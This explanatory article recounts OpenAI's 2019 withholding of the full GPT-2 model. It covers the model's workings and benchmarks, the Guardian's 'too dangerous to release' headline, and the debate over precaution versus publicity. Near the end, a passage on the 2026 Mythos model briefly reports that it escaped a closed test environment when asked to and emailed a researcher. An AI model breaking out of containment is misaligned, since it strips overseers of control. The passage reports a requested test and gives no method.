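# The Guardian's 2019 Report on OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Argument over "Too Dangerous to Release"

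## What was GPT-2, and what did OpenAI hold back?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI, an AI research company in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page in passable English. OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a much smaller version of it, but withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Guardian ran a story by Alex Hern about the decision the same day. People then argued over whether OpenAI was taking a sensible precaution or seeking publicity for a fairly modest advance.

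### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied the announcement, start from a standard piece of arithmetic. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end:

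p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A program that can estimate each factor on the right can also generate text. Suppose the prompt is "The ferry was an hour late, so the passengers" (the example and its numbers are invented). The model might give "waited" a probability of 30%, "were" 15% and "sang" 0.1%, with the rest spread over the remaining vocabulary. The program picks one word at random according to those probabilities, say "waited", and adds it to the text. It then uses the longer text as the new input, and "on", "for" and "in" now have high probabilities. After a few more rounds, the passengers have "waited on the quay and watched the rain", and no step has checked whether any of this is true.

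For the samples it showed the public, OpenAI had GPT-2 pick each word at random from a short list of the most probable ones, which kept out the strangest choices. The same prompt therefore gave a different text each time, and some of the texts were poor. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), says that it "takes a few tries to get a good sample". About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. Even good samples sometimes repeated themselves, changed subject for no reason, or described fires burning under water.

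GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 of them, and it can take account of at most 1,024 tokens at a time. According to notes on GPT-2 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts language models for download, the model is trained to predict the next token in a stretch of text. The correct answers are the same stretch shifted one token along, and a mask hides whatever comes later. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Because the text supplies the correct answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can train on as much text as they can collect and process.

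### The data and the four sizes

OpenAI wanted text that was varied but not junk. Its researchers had found much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, unintelligible. They therefore relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages, collecting only those linked from posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's tally of approving votes). Radford and colleagues treat this as a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. This produced 45 million links, none later than December 2017. After removing duplicates, cleaning up the text and taking out Wikipedia, which many language tests draw on, the researchers had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

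GPT-2 contained few new ideas. It is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and it largely follows the design of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. OpenAI called it "a direct scale-up", with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. This matters to the later argument because another laboratory with enough computers could reproduce a result that came mainly from scale without knowing any secret technique.

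The researchers trained four versions and called the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2. Accounts of the episode disagree about the sizes of the others because OpenAI miscounted. The February paper gives 117 million, 345 million and 762 million parameters for the three smaller versions. OpenAI later corrected these to 124 million, 355 million and 774 million, the figures used in its November report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). So 117M and 124M are the same model, and likewise for the other pairs. The figure for the largest version also changed slightly, from 1,542 million to the 1,558 million that OpenAI used in a follow-up post in August.

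| Size in the February paper | Corrected size | Layers | Accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test | On 14 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 45.99% | Released |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 55.48% | Withheld |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 60.12% | Withheld |
| 1,542M | 1,558M | 48 | 63.24% | Withheld |

Readers can check the corrected count from a few design figures, using the kind of formula that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) sets out. The smallest version represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Its 50,257-token vocabulary therefore takes 50,257 × 768 parameters, about 38.6 million, and the 1,024 input positions add another 0.8 million. Each of the twelve layers needs roughly 12 × 768² parameters, or 7.1 million, which adds 85 million and brings the total to a little over 124 million.

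### How good it was

OpenAI tested GPT-2 on standard benchmarks without any training on the benchmarks' own examples, an arrangement known as zero-shot. It beat the previous record on seven of the eight language-modelling datasets that the researchers tried. OpenAI also gave human scores for some of its tests:

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 70.70% | 63.7% | 92%+ |
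| LAMBADA | 63.24% | 59.23% | 95%+ |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |

In the Winograd test, a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to. In "the box would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the box. If the last word were "narrow", "it" would be the door. The result was given a lot of weight for its size. The test has only 273 examples, so a gain of seven percentage points amounts to about nineteen more correct answers, and guessing between two candidates would get about half of them right. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which a person can guess only after reading a good stretch of the text before it. The raw score was 52.66%. The higher figure came after the researchers filtered out very common words, which are rarely the right ending.

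WebText, the millions of web pages used to train GPT-2, might have contained answers to the tests. Radford and colleagues checked by searching it for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in the tests. They found some overlap and judged that it improved the results slightly but consistently. Only one example from the Winograd test appeared in WebText in a context that gave away the answer.

GPT-2 was much weaker on practical tasks, and the researchers wrote that its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. They got it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end and letting it continue. Its summaries averaged 21.40 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 32.75 for the best specialised system and 20.98 for three sentences picked at random from the article. In translation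 from French to English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of closeness to human translations, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Even this score surprised them, because they had tried to remove non-English pages from the data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly in a test where systems that could look up information answered 30 to 50%.

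*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 2 seconds, with a 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The benchmark scores do little to explain why anyone worried, since GPT-2's summaries scored barely better than random sentences. OpenAI was concerned about what GPT-2 did best, which was to produce fluent text in whatever style the prompt suggested, including a news report about the discovery of talking unicorns. The evidence for this ability was weaker than the benchmark scores because OpenAI had picked the samples in its announcement by hand. It admitted this, but believed they were "not too unrepresentative".

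### What OpenAI published and what it kept

In 2019, AI researchers who published a paper normally published the software too. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based partly on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes this as routine and expected. Other researchers need the code to repeat an experiment, and they need the weights (the trained values of the model's parameters) to confirm that the model performs as reported. Publishing both also lets anyone else download the model and use it for any purpose.

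OpenAI followed the custom in part. On 14 February it released:

- the technical paper;
- the smallest of the four models, with its weights;
- the sampling code, which runs a trained model to produce text.

It withheld:

- the weights of the three larger models, including GPT-2 proper;
- the WebText dataset;
- the training code.

OpenAI also let people see some of the full model's unedited writing. An early, undated copy of the notes to its code, preserved on the code-hosting site DAGsHub, points readers to a file of samples generated without a prompt and without restricting the model's word choices to a short list of probable words. Outsiders could therefore judge the output to some degree, but they could not choose what the model wrote about.

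The withheld weights would have let people run GPT-2 at once or fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set of texts to make it better at one kind of writing. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, the full model's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The withheld dataset and training code would only have saved work for someone who meant to build an equivalent model and could pay for the computing. The paper already described how the researchers had gathered the data and how many layers each model had.

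### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI listed four ways in which it could imagine people misusing a system like GPT-2:

- generating misleading news articles;
- impersonating others online;
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

None of these abuses was new in 2019, and OpenAI did not suggest otherwise. People already ran disinformation campaigns with paid staff and fake accounts, and OpenAI argued that a program that wrote fluent text to order would make them cheaper. Its evidence was the samples and one demonstration closer to an actual abuse, in which the model, after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, could write new reviews to match a chosen star rating and product category. The company reported no experiment on whether the text would fool readers, and no case of anyone using a language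 model in these ways. It also listed benefits it expected from the same technology, including writing assistants and better speech recognition.

Another reason concerned the field's habits more than this particular model. In its charter, a statement of principles published the year before, OpenAI had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It now presented GPT-2 as a possible early instance of this, and as a test case for publication norms, the shared expectations in a field about what to publish, when and to whom. It pointed out that people in biotechnology and computer security had argued about such norms for years. From computer security it took the term "responsible disclosure", which there means keeping a flaw private until someone can fix it and then publishing it. The comparison is loose, because no single party could fix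 the public's readiness to believe what it reads the way a software company can fix its product. A delay could at most give people time to prepare.

OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision today", and that some researchers had the technical ability to reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It expected its approach to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also urged governments to track the spread and abilities of such systems more systematically. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which has since become associated with the episode.

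In February, OpenAI did not promise to release anything more, only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same web page, when it put out the second-smallest model. The term meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and checking the effects between steps. By November, when OpenAI released the full model, Solaiman and colleagues were describing the February decision as the first step of a staged release. That is a fair description of what happened, but OpenAI had announced no such schedule in February.

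## What did the Guardian report, and what did its test show?

Alex Hern's story for the Guardian (2019) appeared on 14 February, the day of OpenAI's announcement, under the headline "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". OpenAI had given a few journalists early access to GPT-2, and the Guardian tried its own prompts on the model.

### What GPT-2 wrote for the Guardian

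The technology site BetaNews described two of the prompts in *Fake news*. One was the opening line of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which GPT-2 continued plausibly. The other was a news story, to which GPT-2 added made-up quotations from politicians. UnHerd (2019), a British opinion site, mentioned another prompt, "roses are red, violets are blue". GPT-2 continued it with blank verse that UnHerd's writer found "genuinely haunting", and when Hern tried again, it produced something more like a literary memoir.

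GPT-2 produced both continuations the same way, by predicting the next word. News reports about politics usually quote somebody, so after the first few sentences, a politician's name, the word "said" and an opening quotation mark all become likely. Made-up speech is normal in a novel, but in a news report it can attribute false statements to real people.

The Next Web, a technology news site, reprinted a similar fake. The prompt was two sentences about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear material in Cincinnati. GPT-2 added the railway line, an email from the Department of Energy and a statement by "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary". The energy secretary at the time was Rick Perry. GPT-2 also placed Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati. A reader could confirm that the report was fake in a couple of minutes, but only if they already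 suspected it.

Journalists disagreed about how good GPT-2's text was. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* reports that Bloomberg called the train story "convincing", while The Verge thought GPT-2's writing was generally "easily identifiable as non-human". Both were giving impressions of text they knew a machine had written.

### What a handful of samples can show

The Guardian's test added some evidence to OpenAI's own, because the model produced striking text from prompts the newspaper had chosen. OpenAI had hand-picked the samples in its announcement. But journalists also select their examples, and neither BetaNews nor UnHerd reports how many attempts failed.

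This matters because each try at a prompt produces a new sample. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At OpenAI's success rate of about 50% for familiar subjects such as Brexit, a reporter who made three tries would get at least one good sample with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

The rate was probably lower for stranger subjects. OpenAI's best-known sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and Cockburn (2019) noted in the Independent article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that it reportedly took ten attempts. At a success rate of 50%, nine failures in a row would happen once in 512 times. Either the model did much worse on unicorns, or OpenAI rejected some acceptable samples while looking for an excellent one. The chosen text still contains errors.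 The unicorns are named after "their distinctive horn" but are "four-horned" in the next sentence. Scientists solve a mystery "after almost two centuries", although the prompt presents the herd as a new discovery.

The table compares OpenAI's figure with a rate of 10%, which is only an illustration of a harder prompt.

| Success rate per try | At least one good sample in 3 tries | At least one good sample in 10 tries |
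|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |

Someone who sees only the successful sample cannot tell which row it came from. How much the failure rate matters depends on the kind of abuse. A propagandist who wants one good article can generate ten and throw away nine, so a low success rate is a small nuisance. A spammer who wants to post thousands of messages without reading them needs most of them to pass. OpenAI said it was worried about abuse "at scale", where the failure rate is important.

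A fairer test would fix the prompts and the number of tries beforehand and keep every result. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, had done something a little like this. He recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport. When he posted samples for colleagues on Slack, a workplace messaging service, he noted which had come out on the first try and which had taken more. He thought the samples alarmed people quite a bit. A first attempt is better evidence of what the model usually does than the best of ten, though this was still one person's informal trial.

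The Guardian's test could not show whether GPT-2 would deceive readers, because Hern knew where the text came from. To find out, someone would have to show machine-written and human-written articles to people who did not know which was which.

The test also could not show whether anyone would misuse the model. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Wired that a person with "malicious intent" could use it to "generate high-quality fake news", as The Week reported. UnHerd's writer doubted that this was the main danger. The writer thought fake news was limited by its potential audience rather than by a shortage of articles. It could spread only among people who lacked the skill or desire to check its references, though that could still be a great many people. The writer worried more about fake reviews swamping sites such as TripAdvisor, and about more lies and hatred on Twitter.

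The disagreement is about what limits each kind of abuse. One false news story can reach millions of readers, so making it easier to write may matter little. Fake reviews do their damage largely through numbers, so easier writing could matter a lot. Good samples are consistent with either view. The Guardian's results showed only that one step in a possible abuse had become easier, so BetaNews went too far in presenting them as the reason OpenAI would not "unleash" GPT-2 on the public.

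### The headline and OpenAI's own words

OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called both the decision and its discussion of it "an experiment". OpenAI did not use the word "dangerous" in its explanation.

Even so, the Guardian's headline is a reasonable summary in some respects. OpenAI did hold the model back, citing the harm people might do with it. Some of those who saw GPT-2 before the announcement were seriously worried. Cameron told Shevlane that people had said things like "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the US congressional elections of November 2018. The headline's wording, "may be too dangerous", is also quite close to OpenAI's stated position. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said on the record that it withheld GPT-2 because it was not completely sure the model was safe, and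 that it had not meant journalists to think it knew the model to be dangerous.

But OpenAI had not reached even a provisional verdict on whether the risks outweighed the benefits, although "too dangerous to release" also suggests that it had. BetaNews quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, as saying that researchers had to experiment with such models to learn what they could do, and that many outsiders were better at thinking up malicious uses. Cameron remembered similar uncertainty inside the company. Staff asked one another whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about, and people, himself included, were "pretty confused".

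The headline also tied the danger to GPT-2, the model OpenAI had just built. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's representatives said they were more concerned about AI text generators in general than about GPT-2 specifically. Clark, quoted in The Week, said that the company was "not sounding the alarm", but that this might change after two or three more years of progress. He was mainly concerned about what would come next.

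The story under the headline seems to have been more careful. In a passage that The Week quoted, the Guardian reported that OpenAI was departing from its usual practice "to allow more time to discuss the ramifications". That is an accurate account of OpenAI's stated purpose. The words in the story's web address are milder too: "Elon Musk-backed AI writes convincing news fiction". (Musk had co-founded OpenAI but was no longer involved.)

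The Next Web saw the same gap across the press. It found most of the reporting "quite deep" but not the headlines, and thought much of the public would have seen only the headlines while scrolling through a news aggregator. It partly blamed OpenAI, whose email to journalists was half about a particular system and half about the ethics of releasing such systems at all. This seems plausible, since a journalist who received both together could easily take the general worry as a finding about GPT-2.

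Other outlets' headlines ranged from more careful than the Guardian's to plainly wrong. On 15 February the Independent ran almost the same words without "may": "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators". The creators had not said this, so the headline was an error, not just a loose paraphrase. Cockburn repeated the claim in his first sentence. He quoted OpenAI's concern about deceptive and abusive language, but left out its admission that it was not sure the decision was right. A speaker on the podcast Practical AI recalled a Wired article about the "AI that was too dangerous to release", which at least suggests what a reader or listener might remember.

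MIT Technology Review's headline was as dramatic as the Guardian's but more faithful to OpenAI's announcement. *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (Knight, 2019) named a particular harm, called it a risk, and attributed no verdict to OpenAI. The article opened with an invented report of Russia declaring war on the United States. A blog on Ghanaian politics reposted the article a day later under the title "The brilliant language AI too dangerous to release".

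### The phrase after February 2019

Later accounts left out the doubt. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* described a model "so good at generating fake news" that OpenAI had decided not to release it. In November, when OpenAI published the full model, the Independent ran *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019). The phrase was now in quotation marks, as if somebody at OpenAI had used it, and "deemed" left unclear who had made that judgment. The words match the Independent's own headline from February.

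A summary can be more accurate without being much longer. In *GPT-2 five years later*, the programmer Willison (2024) wrote that OpenAI had withheld the full model because of concerns about "potentially harmful ways that technology could be used". This wording gives the reason for the decision without presenting the harm as a finding.

The difference affects what people conclude from the later release. RubicOnline (2026), a student newspaper, brought up GPT-2 while discussing Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had shared with a limited group of more than 40 technology companies. Its writer wrote that OpenAI had also called its model too dangerous seven years earlier. The writer's favourite headline from 2019 was "AI Can Write Just Like Me. Brace for the Robot Apocalypse", which the Guardian had put on a column by Hannah Jane Parkinson accompanying Hern's story. The article added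 that OpenAI had released the full model by November 2019.

Releasing GPT-2 nine months later would look like an admission of error if OpenAI had declared it too dangerous to release, but not if OpenAI had said it was unsure and wanted time, since that left a later release open. The comparison with Mythos also leaves out a difference in evidence. RubicOnline itself reported that Mythos had escaped from a closed test environment when asked to try, and had emailed a researcher. In February 2019, OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2 was samples of text and a program that wrote fake reviews.

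In June 2026, the phrase "too dangerous to release" circulated online as a quote from Dario Amodei. Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, so the attribution made it seem that he was repeating himself. He co-wrote OpenAI's announcement with six other people, and he shares responsibility equally for its warnings about misuse and its statement that OpenAI was not sure about the decision. Co-writing the announcement is not evidence that he used the phrase.

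Another of the seven, Miles Brundage, had already objected to a different retelling. In March 2025, he accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch in a company post on its approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

By late 2026, people were using the phrase "too dangerous to release" about much more powerful systems. Citing more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Raw Story put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks in its headline for *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, described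 a fear that the systems were becoming too powerful "to ever be safely released". This claim is much stronger than OpenAI's about GPT-2, and it came from unnamed employees who suspected that their leaders were too intent on winning the AI race to care.

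## Was the decision a precaution or publicity?

OpenAI emailed a few journalists about GPT-2 before it told other researchers. The journalists were under a press embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, which is why so many stories appeared on 14 February. The Next Web considered this a fairly normal way to announce new technology. Researchers were more annoyed that some journalists could use the full model. The Guardian had tried it, and so had reporters at Axios, who described the dispute in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019).

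Matt Gardner, who worked on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had. He took the embargo as a sign that the publicity was deliberate: "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected that outsiders could not judge how advanced or frightening the model was, because OpenAI had shown it to journalists and not to independent experts. Meanwhile, the public was reading headlines like the Guardian's about a robot apocalypse. EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model from the public, but thought it should at least have given academics full access.

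Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, talked openly about the press strategy in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, on the day of the announcement. He compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers would not lead their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had done roughly that because it knew journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage. Clark hoped that giving them a way to write about those risks would produce a better discussion, though he called this a hypothesis. OpenAI plainly wanted attention, and the dispute was about its motives and whether the danger justified seeking it.

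### Was the danger exaggerated?

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks". Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also generate fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies.

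LeCun's joke about babies implies that the ability to write falsehoods is nothing new. But OpenAI was concerned about quantity, and humans can't write as fast as GPT-2 or be copied as easily. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told 80,000 Hours that GPT-2 was impressive partly because it could produce coherent text at a superhuman rate and scale. He also mentioned that trained AI systems in general are easy to copy.

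Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made a more careful case in a blog post whose text appears on Zeus News. In 2015 he had trained a neural network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, and he had considered the risk real ever since. He agreed that the technology was dangerous but thought GPT-2 was good, ordinary work that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced within a month or two. He also thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to win wide attention for immature research. He found it plausible that its staff were sincerely worried, and likely that they had also orchestrated the coverage.

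How special GPT-2 looked depended on the test. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the correct words probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, compared GPT-2's perplexity on two benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 and the previous best model 18.3. Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that this improvement of 0.8 had made the model dangerous. But on LAMBADA, which depends on longer context, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous best 99. OpenAI was worried about long, coherent text, so the LAMBADA result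 is more relevant.

Zelikman was replying to The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in which Hugh Zhang argued that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. Zhang pointed out that OpenAI had selected the unicorn prompt as well as the continuation. A nonsensical sentence may seem to belong in a story about talking unicorns. After Alec Radford of OpenAI told him he had looked at the wrong page of unselected samples, Zhang acknowledged that the raw output was much closer to the showcase stories than he had thought.

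Zelikman's best answer was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause, which needs very little coherence. When somebody flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, their nearly identical wording showed that they were fake. A language model could word each comment differently, and a two-sentence comment may be too short to contain the contradictions that spoil a page-long story. This was still a prediction, because neither writer had tested whether readers would accept GPT-2's comments as human.

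### What a delay could achieve

Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise". He thought it slowed researchers without making anyone safer in the long term. Anandkumar argued that it would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources, while malicious groups could rebuild the model from the published ideas. Google had fully released BERT, another large language model, less than six months before OpenAI's decision, and much research had already built on it. EFF feared that OpenAI's example would weaken the social pressure on companies to publish data and code, which they often have commercial reasons to keep private.

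Much of this depends on how hard it was to rebuild GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, worked out a rough figure the day after the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, began with OpenAI's previous model, GPT, which took a month to train on eight GPUs, the graphics chips commonly used for this work. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that it would need 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs each for $7.34 an hour, and ten of them would cost:

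$7.34 × 24 hours × 30 days × 10 servers ≈ $53,000

Howard rounded this to $50,000 and thought trial and error might double it. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. GPT-2 had closer to thirteen times as many parameters as GPT, and Howard assumed that any extra passes through the data would cancel out OpenAI's improvements in efficiency. Shevlane later put the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, but he also quotes researchers at the software company Salesforce who put it at $250,000. A government or a large company could afford any of these sums.

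Howard expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to replicate the model, and he thought such a warning period was valuable. He compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, in which an attacker uses a flaw before anyone can prepare. Specialists had warned about language models before, but in his experience people did not take such warnings seriously until they could see the problem happening.

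He also saw a serious problem with withholding the model. A price of about $100,000 would stop small organisations from building their own, but not a foreign power trying to influence an election, which he considered the most likely abuser. The only practical defence he could think of was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation, and most of the people who might do this could not afford to build their own model. When he considered whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, he concluded, "Frankly, I don't know." About a week later, however, he told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here, even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

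Zhang thought that publicity would protect people against GPT-2. In The Gradient, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about photo editing are harder to fool. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs when few people realised this was possible, whereas Photoshop has done limited harm because everyone knows about it. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2, if necessary after a short delay with a fixed end date.

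Zelikman doubted that people could adapt to fake text so easily, because they use language for almost all their communication. If readers could no longer tell people from programs, websites might have to verify their users' identities, or people might retreat into small circles of trusted contacts. This answers the Photoshop comparison well, but it does not show that withholding one model would help. Zelikman himself expected someone to put an equivalent model online within months. He mainly hoped the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond.

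Bowman's objection is therefore strong against an indefinite refusal but weaker against a delay of a few months, and OpenAI had not made clear which it intended. Zelikman defended the vagueness. He could not say how long the law and the field would take to catch up, and he thought that promising to release the model only once better laws existed would sound like a threat.

### Missing evidence and a borrowed term

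EFF also complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without anything like a rigorous assessment. Later that month, Amanda Askell and Brundage, both research scientists at OpenAI, faced critics in a live panel held by the machine-learning podcast TWIML, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). TWIML had also invited Anandkumar, Stephen Merity and Robert Munro, some of the most outspoken voices in the online argument. According to VentureBeat, Askell and Brundage said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm. They said OpenAI had also considered giving access to vetted researchers or companies.

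This puts the burden of proof on those who favour release. The position is coherent, but it leaves the risk unassessed. Clark had asked on Twitter who should assess the risk of a system whose abilities people could discover only by testing it, and how. EFF answered that a single organisation probably could not judge its own work objectively and should consult a wider group of experts before making such a decision.

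EFF was right that OpenAI had acted on a suspicion, and OpenAI's own staff came to share part of the criticism. The senior employee Shevlane calls Cameron recalled that in April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions about release.

Some of the wider consultation followed in early March, when OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, hosted a dinner on the subject. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) say the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Shevlane reports that the guests did not agree on whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it, though one senior manager left keen to explore adding such a check.

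EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure." It argued that the comparison with software flaws failed because no vendor could fix people's vulnerability to fake text and because OpenAI had set no date for full release. EFF also argued that waiting would not reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would reproduce the model in the meantime while the public remained poorly informed.

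The warning period that Howard favoured partly justifies the term, since people can prepare for fake text even if nobody can patch it. But a warning period needs an end, and OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

### What OpenAI's staff said about their motives

The best evidence on motive comes from Shevlane's interviews, in which OpenAI employees gave three reasons for the decision. One was worry about misuse, which grew as the model improved during training. Cameron's fake news samples had caused alarm, and another employee mentioned the political background, including misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections.

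They also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron called withholding the model "a symbolic thing" as well as a protection, and wondered what would happen if OpenAI did something different from the default. He thought researchers had to start changing their publication norms while the effort would still "seem like a big joke", or they would not be ready five years later, when it mattered. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, agreed that "some symbolism" was involved.

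The remaining reason was that OpenAI wanted to introduce the subject to the public before a competitor did. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release such models in the usual way and say little about the dangers. He recalled them thinking, "We should try and frame this." Being first also had a practical use, because OpenAI could not withhold an ability that another laboratory had already released.

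Shevlane spoke to 37 people between 2019 and 2021. They were not a random sample, and most of the researchers he emailed never replied. He did not have free access to OpenAI's internal affairs. Cameron spoke in 2020 or later, after a long public argument, and readers cannot check his account against his real name or position. Shevlane joined DeepMind, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, in April 2022, after drafting the thesis but before finishing its revisions.

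Earlier documents support the first two motives. In a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, OpenAI staff and academics, mostly from Oxford and Cambridge, had asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. On the day of the GPT-2 announcement, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was trying to establish an explicit norm. The staff therefore cannot have invented these concerns later to answer their critics. The evidence for the wish to get in before Google is mainly Cameron's memory, but it seems unlikely that Cameron would invent a motive that is not especially flattering.

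A financial motive is harder to rule out. In 2019 OpenAI was raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit, and Shevlane notes that many onlookers assumed it wanted to impress investors. The employees he quotes on the decision do not mention this motive, but they would have had little reason to volunteer it. The attention could also have helped OpenAI raise money even if nobody had intended it.

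The researchers' hostility is weak evidence either way, because they had reasons to resent even a sincere warning. Shevlane points out that anyone who claims to have built something new and dangerous is also claiming novelty. Many academics already thought that company laboratories won too much credit and too many citations through marketing. They also feared that one laboratory could spoil the public's view of AI for the whole field and bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding after disappointed expectations. One compared exaggerating progress to running up credit-card debt that the field would eventually have to repay.

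Putting journalists ahead of researchers made this worse, since researchers considered it their own job to find out what a model could do. But not everyone who objected to the press briefing opposed the decision. Shevlane quotes one researcher who thought OpenAI was right to withhold the larger model but had explained its reasons in the wrong way and to the wrong audience.

### Warning people requires publicity

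OpenAI could have kept the weights private without saying why. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that researchers had held back models and code before, but that this time OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and invited debate. Saying nothing would have protected the weights equally well and spared OpenAI the accusation of a stunt, but it would not have warned anyone or set a precedent. Askell added that it was more honest to tell people about the decision, so that those who disagreed could at least see the reasoning.

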